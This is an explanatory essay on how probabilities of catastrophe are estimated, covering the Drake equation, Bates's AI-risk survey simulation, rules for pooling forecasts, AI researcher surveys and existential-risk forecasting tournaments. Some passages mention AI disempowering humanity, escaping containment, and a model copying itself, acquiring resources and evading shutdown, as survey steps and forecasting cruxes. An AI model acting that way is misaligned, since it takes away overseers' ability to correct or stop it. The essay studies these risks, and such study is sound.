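The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, yet nobody has found a sign of another civilisation. Astronomers call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everyone was. The usual way to estimate how many civilisations we should be able to detect is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

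1. the number of stars that form each year;
2. the fraction of stars with planets;
3. the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets;
4. the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins;
5. the fraction of those on which intelligence develops;
6. the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable;
7. the number of years for which they stay detectable.

Astronomers can measure the first two fairly well, but the later ones are largely guesses. Almost everyone who uses the equation still enters a single number for each. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show how badly this can go wrong.

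In the toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, independently of the others. Using the middle of each range, 0.1, as a point estimate gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A Monte Carlo simulation that uses the full ranges produces an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time. The point estimates understate the chance of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

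The average number of civilisations is 100 either way. In the simulation, the median draw produces about nine civilisations, but about 2% of draws produce more than a thousand and pull the average up. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) gives a simpler example in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but finding no aliens would be unsurprising because there is a 50% chance that none exist.

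For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first drew each factor at random from the values that other researchers had published, then repeated the exercise with ranges of their own. N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, so it can be below 1.

| | Published values, recombined | The authors' own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
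| Chance that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

The ranges are guesses too, and the result depends mostly on one of them, the range for the rate at which life begins. This range is a lognormal curve with a median of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. About 42% of the curve lies below one origin per 10 billion planets, so it behaves much like the coin. Even with the most optimistic published values for everything else, this range alone leaves a 41% chance that N is below 1. A chemist who could narrow the rate to a few orders of magnitude would get a different answer. But the claim that nobody can do this yet is much easier to defend than any single value for the rate.

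### Bates's survey and simulation

Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if someone builds AGI. The fund gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its plans substantially. Carlsmith's was the only model of AI risk Bates found with a number on every step, and Bates adapted it to the fund's question. The new version assumes that AGI exists, drops the 2070 deadline, and adds a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic.

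The inputs came from 42 readers of three online forums where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Each gave a single number for each step, assuming the earlier ones:

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 72.8% |
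| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%. Each of these averages is the geometric mean of the answers' odds (the nth root of the product of n odds), converted back to a probability.

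Bates then simulated 5,000 estimates. Each was the product of six answers, one per question, drawn separately and at random from the respondents' answers to that question. About 51% of the simulated estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. Bates put less weight on that figure than on the claim that we are more likely than not to live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

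The essay explains that low and high draws do not cancel out in a product. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% cannot raise that. Six draws of 60% would give 4.7%. One very low answer is therefore enough to make a simulated estimate low, while a high estimate needs high answers to all six questions.

Open Philanthropy, which ran a successor to the Future Fund's contest, gave the essay a third prize of $25,000. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and wrote that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton".

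### The choice of average

Bates is right that most simulated estimates are low, but that doesn't make 1.6% the right probability to bet at. Suppose a chain has two independent steps, and an analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, while their median and geometric mean are both 9%. (The geometric mean of odds, Bates's choice, is 12.5%.)

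Among 400 such chains, 100 with each combination, the outcome happens in about 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100, or one in four. An analyst who sold a $100 bet on every chain at $9 each would collect $3,600 and pay out about $10,000. The fair price is $25, which corresponds to the mean probability of 25%.

When inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5, so an analyst who used 0.5 for each step instead of a range would also have reached 25%. Replacing single guesses with ranges around the same averages therefore lowers the median but doesn't change the mean, which is the probability that matters for a bet.

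Ranges matter so much in the Fermi case because the question is about 100 billion stars at once, and the same unknown factors apply to all of them. If the chance of life beginning is tiny, it is tiny for every star. In the toy example, the chance that one particular star has a civilisation is one in a billion, with or without ranges. The AI question resembles this one-star question because it concerns one planet. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is the average, 18%.

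The essay's own results contradict 1.6% as a betting probability. About 5% of the simulated estimates are 50% or higher. If that 5% is the chance of living in such a world, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, which is already more than 1.6%. The plain mean of all 5,000 simulated estimates is about 9.6%. When a reader asked, Bates also took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each question and multiplied the six means, which gave 9.7%. With independent inputs, the two figures should match apart from small effects of missing answers and random sampling, so the simulation was not needed to find the mean. The fall from 18.7% to about 9.7% came from using a different average for each question, and the further fall to 1.6% came from the average Bates used at the end.

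### Correlated answers

Picking each answer separately treats the steps as independent. If they are not, the mean of the product of two inputs X and Y is

mean(XY) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + Cov(X, Y).

In the two-step example, suppose the steps are perfectly correlated, so that both are 0.1 or both are 0.9. The covariance is then 0.16, which raises the mean from 25% to 41%. The geometric mean stays at 9%, so anyone who looks only at that figure will miss the change.

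Bates warned that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and the survey answers are somewhat correlated. Keeping each respondent's six answers together, instead of mixing them with other people's, raises the mean from 9.6% to 17.3%, apparently because some respondents were more worried than others about several steps at once. Mixing the answers creates thousands of imaginary respondents who are worried about one step but not the next. That would make sense if people differed because they made unrelated mistakes about separate steps. But if they differ because they have different overall pictures of how AI will develop, the answers should stay together, since someone who turns out to be wrong about one step deserves less trust on the others.

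The same 42 questionnaires therefore support very different headlines:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers at random and multiply, then take the mean | 9.6% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers at random and multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

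The lowest figure is also sensitive to a few answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question.

Modelling survival as a chain of conditions could reverse the conclusion, as it does with single guesses, because most simulated worlds would then look doomed. Bates tested a shorter chain, with some steps merged, and still found many low-risk worlds, but every version of the model was a chain of steps to disaster. Bates acknowledged that the essay dealt only with uncertainty about the inputs and left the model's structure for later work.

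### What the spread adds

Bates replied to the critics that a spread of possible risks can call for different decisions from a known risk with the same mean, so no single average was the main point. Bates compared it to buying a house in a neighbourhood where the average yearly risk of an electrical fire is 10%. A builder then explains that houses wired by one careless electrician have a 50% risk and the rest about 1%. The buyer should find out who wired the house before buying expensive insurance, because the right response is to replace the wiring if the careless electrician did it and to do very little otherwise.

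The two-step example shows how much such knowledge can be worth. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 million, and a precaution that fully prevents it costs $20 million. The precaution is worth buying at a 25% risk. But if research could first reveal the probability of each step, the decision-maker would buy the precaution only if the risk turned out to be 81%. The expected cost, including disasters that still happen when the risk is 9% or 1%, would fall from $20 million to $9.75 million. The research is therefore worth up to $10.25 million, whereas it would be worth nothing if the risk were 25% with nothing more to learn.

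Bates therefore recommended separate plans for high-risk and low-risk worlds, and more research into which we live in. The most useful question seemed to be whether people could contain an AI trying to take power. The self-described experts gave the disempowerment step 75.9%, while the whole sample gave it 57.0%, and this difference accounted for most of the gap between the two groups' totals.

This is a good argument for studying individual steps, but the survey can't show how much there is to learn. A respondent who believes that a fair coin, tossed in 2040, will decide humanity's fate would answer 50%. So would one who thinks that making AI safe is equally likely to be so easy that the risk is 1% or so hard that it is 99%, but only this second respondent expects research to help. Bates asked for single numbers, so the spread in the simulation measures disagreement between 42 people. Treating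 it as a spread of possible worlds assumes that each answer is the correct risk in some world, and that the share of respondents who gave it is the probability that we live in that world.

### Pooling different people's probabilities

Someone with several possible values in mind for a probability should bet at their mean. No such rule settles how to combine the probabilities of several people, because it depends on what each of them knows. The three common choices are the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%:

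| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Lowest answer becomes 1 in a billion | 13.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Highest answer becomes 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts is correct and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it as the better rough rule, partly because probabilities pooled this way still add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event should be a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. Rescaling the three numbers fixes the total, but then the pooled probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

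The arithmetic mean also prevents one overconfident optimist from making a serious risk look negligible. In the table, the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of about 15 when one expert moves from 0.1% to 1 in a billion. If the other four might be right, a government deciding whether to prepare should hardly change its plans in response.

But an overconfident pessimist can do similar damage to the arithmetic mean. If nine people give a lottery ticket a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth person says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100. The median is unaffected by the tenth answer, so it suits groups that may include a few badly mistaken members. But it can also exclude the answer of the only person who knows the subject. Suppose the question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people treat the sequence as random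 and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same as in the lottery example, so no formula that uses only the numbers can get both cases right.

The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to extreme answers. This helps when better-informed people give more extreme answers, as often happens when everyone follows the same news but some have seen more of it. The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone agrees that a discovery should triple the odds of a catastrophe, the pooled odds triple too. The arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks this property.

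Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the experts' answers. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, gather independent evidence and end at 25%. Each expert's evidence cuts the odds to a third of their starting value, so the combined evidence should cut them to a ninth, or a probability of 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. All three pooling rules give 25% in both cases. An analyst can do better only by asking the experts where they started and how much of their evidence they share.

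The geometric mean of odds has done well on questions with known answers. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions with answers from 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. On 847 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved each score by at least 0.013, which is more than the gap between the best and worst rules. But Brier scores don't help much with rare events, where the choice of rule matters most. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 200 and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 300,000.

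## Surveys of AI researchers: how the question changes the answer

Bates's inputs came from 42 readers of online forums about AI risk. The research group AI Impacts has put similar questions to far more people, all of them published AI researchers. Its best-known survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), took place in October 2023, after near-identical ones in 2016 and 2022. The group emailed about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

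Each respondent guessed the probability of catastrophe directly, so errors could not build up across a chain of estimates. But the wording of the question, the format of the answer and who replies can all distort the results, and the 2023 survey has evidence on each.

### Four questions about catastrophe

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that it will exist, everyone estimated how good or bad its long-run effects would be by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end, nearly everyone also answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

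| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effects are "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

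Newspapers usually quoted the 5%. The means are two to three times higher than the medians for most of these questions because the answers are skewed. An answer can be at most 5 points below a median of 5%, but up to 95 points above it. For example, nine invented answers of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 77% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as for the first question.

The second question, about extinction from losing control of AI, had a higher median and mean than the question about extinction from AI advances in general. Yet losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but if the two random groups held the same view, a gap of 3.2 points between their means would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. The same reversal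 appeared in the 2022 survey. Naming a cause probably makes the catastrophe easier to imagine, as in the unpacking experiments with causes of death.

The hundred-year deadline made little difference to the answers. Taken literally, the means imply that nearly 90% of all the risk AI will ever pose falls within the next century. Some respondents may believe that, but others may have paid more attention to the word "extinction" than to the deadline.

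The fourth question has the lowest mean, although it is the only one that assumes very powerful AI will exist. One possible reason is that some people counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". Another is that respondents had to make five numbers add up to 100%, so they could give catastrophe a high number only by giving the other outcomes lower ones. A question that mentions only catastrophe doesn't require them to do this.

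### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked about the timing of powerful AI in two ways that look equivalent. One group of 1,714 people estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

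| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. But the group asked about occupations put the midpoint 69 years later than the group asked about tasks, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. An analyst estimating the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build advanced AI by 2070, could get a figure above 50% from the tasks group and below 50% from the occupations group.

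Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' answers differed. The occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to obstacles. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have considered adoption despite being told not to, since it is easier to picture a machine that can do surgery than a world without surgeons.

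Every question about timing also came in two formats. Half of the respondents were given fixed numbers of years and estimated probabilities, such as the chance that machines could do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years. Either way, each person's answers gave three points showing how the probability rises over time. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves.

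Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance at 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached 50% only at 34. So the first group thought such machines would more likely than not be feasible within 20 years, and the second thought the opposite. The format shouldn't matter to someone with a settled opinion, because a person who gives 17 years for a 50% chance must also give at least 50% for "within 20 years". The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, which is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which is better. Fixed probabilities alone would have given a date of about 2040, and fixed years about 2057.

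Careless reporting can misstate the question people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. Its summary in *Introducing LEAP* gave the average expert's probability of very rapid AI progress by 2030 as 23%. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone who is certain that the share will be 23% expects the panel as a whole to reject that scenario. The institute corrected its report after a reader complained.

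### Percentages and odds

These effects are small compared with the gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, where the public's two median estimates of extinction risk were 5% and 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. For the risk from AI in particular, Grace and colleagues report a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude among college graduates.

The institute changed two things at once. The low group answered in the form "1 in X" and also saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or they may have suggested that a small answer was expected. The form of the answer also matters, because "1 in 10,000,000" is as easy to write as "1 in 10", while 0.00001% looks like a mistake. An experiment could separate the two causes by using four groups: percentages with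 examples, percentages without examples, odds with examples, and odds without examples.

If AI researchers are as easily swayed as the public, their 5% means very little. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace, who leads it, gives several reasons to doubt that they are. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are also unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny probability. Grace knows of only one study that found the effect. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave numbers similar to or higher than those from researchers who had not, although they had presumably seen more examples of rare events.

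The first two points are good arguments against the idea that 5% is a typing convention. They don't address people who have no number in mind and pick 5% because it sounds modest, like titotal's friend guessing about Yellowstone. The last point is weaker because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about it, so their higher estimates may have led them to think about it more, rather than the reverse.

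Experiments could largely settle which format is more valid, at least for risks with known rates. Researchers could ask people in both formats about dangers ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million and compare the answers with the records. The test would need to include common dangers, because a format that merely pushes every answer down could seem accurate for lightning strikes while producing large underestimates for heart disease.

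There are no records for extinction, but people can compare its likelihood with games of chance without giving a number. Anyone who means 5% should think extinction more likely than rolling a double six, which has a probability of 2.8%. Anyone who means 1 in 15 million should think it about as likely as tossing 24 heads in a row. If most of the people who wrote 5% picked the double six as more likely, the percentage format would overstate their belief. This would show only which number better expresses their belief, and the belief could still be wrong. Until someone tests AI researchers this way, the public's answers are a reason to seriously doubt the 5%, but not to replace it with 1 in 15 million.

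### Round numbers

People who guess probabilities prefer round numbers, so the median may look steadier than opinion is. Suppose 42% of respondents answer below 5%, 16% answer exactly 5%, and 42% answer above it. Almost 8% of all respondents could then move from one side of 5% to the other without changing the median. When the median does change, it jumps from one round number to another. Between the first and second questions in the survey, the mean rose by a fifth, while the median doubled from 5% to 10%.

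The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and it was the same for academics and people in industry. Grace and colleagues treat similar agreement on the extinction questions as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a risk worth taking seriously. That is fair, since a majority gave at least 5% each time. But the repeated 5% is weak evidence that opinions hardly moved, because fairly large shifts could leave the median unchanged.

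Rounding also affects the mean because an answer of 50% can mean either even odds or "no idea". If one respondent in ten wrote 50% to mean "no idea", those answers would contribute five percentage points to a mean of 16%. Respondents may also round very small probabilities to 0% or 1%. This hardly affects the median or the arithmetic mean, but it would greatly affect a geometric mean of odds.

### Who replied

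Of the researchers with working addresses, 85% did not take part. On the first extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among all those invited would be 7% if every non-respondent would have given less than 10%, and 92% if every one would have given at least 10%. The true share is surely well inside those limits, but we can't tell where from the survey answers alone.

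AI Impacts took more trouble than most survey organisers do to limit and check for response bias. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the $50 payment was meant to attract people with no particular interest in it. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as likely as average to reply, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a 2019 survey, where respondents were more often academics and had less-cited work than non-respondents.

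AI Impacts has a good reply to the worry that people who fear AI were keener to answer. The median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI, and such people are unlikely to have taken part because of their fears.

The possibility that sceptics refused to take the survey is harder to rule out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. Comparing the two halves' extinction estimates would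 partly test Dietterich's objection.

It would not take many refusals like that to move the median. On the question about long-run effects, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 42.2% gave less. If people with low estimates were only 73% as likely to reply as people with high ones, the two groups would be equally large among everyone invited, and any bigger difference would put the true median below 5%. Reply rates do differ that much between other groups in the sample, such as industry and academia, though those two happened to have the same median. So a median of at least 5% is less certain than it looks, but only a much stronger bias could bring it down to one in a million.

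A response rate of 15% is a problem even though, as Grace and colleagues note, it is normal for a survey of this size.

### What building AI teaches about its effects

AI researchers know how current systems work and how quickly they have improved. This knowledge should help them judge the early steps of a risk chain, such as whether a type of system is feasible. It helps less with judging whether companies will delay a profitable product, how governments will respond to an accident, or whether people could regain control of a system that had escaped. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge outside their field.

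Even on feasibility, opinions seem to depend on more than technical knowledge. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual AI progress. He found that AI experts had expected too little progress, though they did better than superforecasters or the public. This is some evidence that technical expertise helps people forecast what AI can do. It also slightly favours the fixed-probability format, which gives earlier dates, although any format that gives early dates will look good when progress is faster than people expected. The comparison doesn't test the 5%, because experts who correctly predict when powerful AI will arrive may still be wrong about what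 happens next.

### A measure of what the field believes

Thousands of survey answers show that some people who work in AI worry about it threatening humanity's existence. This is the best defence of the surveys, and it holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate. According to AI Impacts, people have often claimed or assumed that nobody in the field has this worry, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Grace adds that decisions about AI always rest on somebody's guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She regards the numbers as rough estimates that call for closer study.

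This defence is sound but limited. A survey with a good sample can show that a large share of AI researchers take the danger seriously, much as an opinion poll can show how people intend to vote. Using the 5% as the probability of catastrophe also requires evidence that researchers' beliefs track the risk, and there is hardly any.

Even as measures of belief, survey results depend on the question. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares its results with those of other surveys. In 2019, researchers who had published at two of the same conferences answered a similar question about long-run effects, and their median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022, 36% of surveyed researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out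 nuclear war. The two figures are not comparable, because someone who gives an event a 1% chance may or may not call it plausible.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as very different from the familiar story about existential threats. The results are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the 2023 survey, 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London team values its answers as a guide to how researchers see the risks and doesn't claim that they predict anything.

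In a newer survey that drew attention in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The closest question from 2023 was what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower", 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose something faster.

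Opinion may well have shifted in the three years between the 35% and the over 50% results, but the difference between them doesn't measure that shift, because the 2023 question had no option to stop and covered AI progress in general. Neither figure can be used in a risk calculation, because one researcher might want to slow down after putting the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and another after putting it at 1% and considering that far too high.

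## Forecasting tournaments and panels: checking forecasters on questions that resolve

A survey can show what AI researchers believe but not whether they forecast well. A forecasting tournament can partly test this, because the same people answer questions about the end of the century and questions that resolve (get a definite answer) within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on existential risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It put 172 questions to 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

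### An eightfold gap over extinction

Participants worked in teams over four stages on their forecasts and the written reasons for them. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The figures for all causes combined come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and cover experts in every field.

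| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

The AI experts gave extinction by AI about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they were a small, non-random group. According to the full results, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement see AI as a leading threat to humanity. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), and those who left may have been more or less worried than those who stayed.

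The superforecasters' medians for separate causes of extinction by 2100 also add up to less than half of their median for all causes. They gave 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, about 0.012% for disease and 0.0043% for natural events such as asteroid impacts. These total 0.47%, compared with 1% for all causes. Some of the gap may come from causes that nobody asked about, and some from adding medians instead of each forecaster's own numbers.

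People who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear war. This may reflect a general pessimism, which makes errors compound across a chain of estimates.

The gap mattered less when the institute asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing extinction. Both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Rewards for answers that come too late

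A tournament normally pays people for accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored soon enough to do that. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the money instead rewarded things such as persuading fellow participants or predicting intermediate steps like a small pandemic. For deadlines after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning higher scores the closer those predictions were. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for such measures because accuracy on extinction can't be scored in time and good substitutes for the outcome are hard to find.

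Reciprocal scoring encourages accuracy if careful people tend to arrive at the truth, because forecasters can then best predict those people's answers by working out the truth. If those people all share an error, a forecaster who shares it gets the best score.

The participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth by this reciprocal score, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who do well on reciprocal scoring also forecast short-run events well, which gives some reason to favor the lower estimates. But the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, as the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community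 and have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have scored better simply because they know one another's views.

### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of an embarrassing result. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. However, people who expect AI to become dangerous only when it far surpasses humans should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years, so the pattern may have another explanation.

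One criticism of the tournament was that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly, so the institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, for a longer debate in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

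The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The final figures differ by a factor of more than 160. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If a catastrophe requires such AI, and we treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts, the sceptics' chance of catastrophe given powerful AI is about 0.13% and the concerned group's is about 23%. The groups therefore disagreed almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The superforecasters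 who answered Carlsmith's questions showed a similar pattern, giving high probabilities to the early premises and low ones to the later premises.

Timing explained much of the rest. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being. The figures for 2100 alone don't show how worried the sceptics were about the longer run.

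The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. A reader of the results noticed that the concerned group began its summary of its own case with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". The sceptics' summary of that case left this claim out. The sceptics may have been imagining a chain of steps that must all happen for disaster to occur, and the concerned group a chain of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. Middling guesses give a low risk with the first kind of chain and a high risk with the second, as the invented chains for Carlsmith's argument showed.

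### Looking for questions that would change minds

The debaters also searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their long-run estimates. They expected one of the best cruxes to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points, so evidence that arrives by 2030 will probably leave most of the disagreement in place. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds.

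In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director describes one of the better cruxes. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. Such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

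That is a tenfold rise, but the sceptics didn't expect to learn much from the question. Their current estimate has to equal the average of what they would believe after each answer:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%.

If a forecaster's estimate of a risk is 0.1%, and an event with a 1% chance of happening would raise it to 1%, there is a 1% chance that the estimate rises by 0.9 percentage points and a 99% chance that it falls by 0.009. The average size of the change is 0.018 points. An event with a 30% chance that would only double the estimate, to 0.2%, would change it by an average of 0.06 points, more than three times as much. The best question is about an event that is fairly likely and would also change the estimate a lot.

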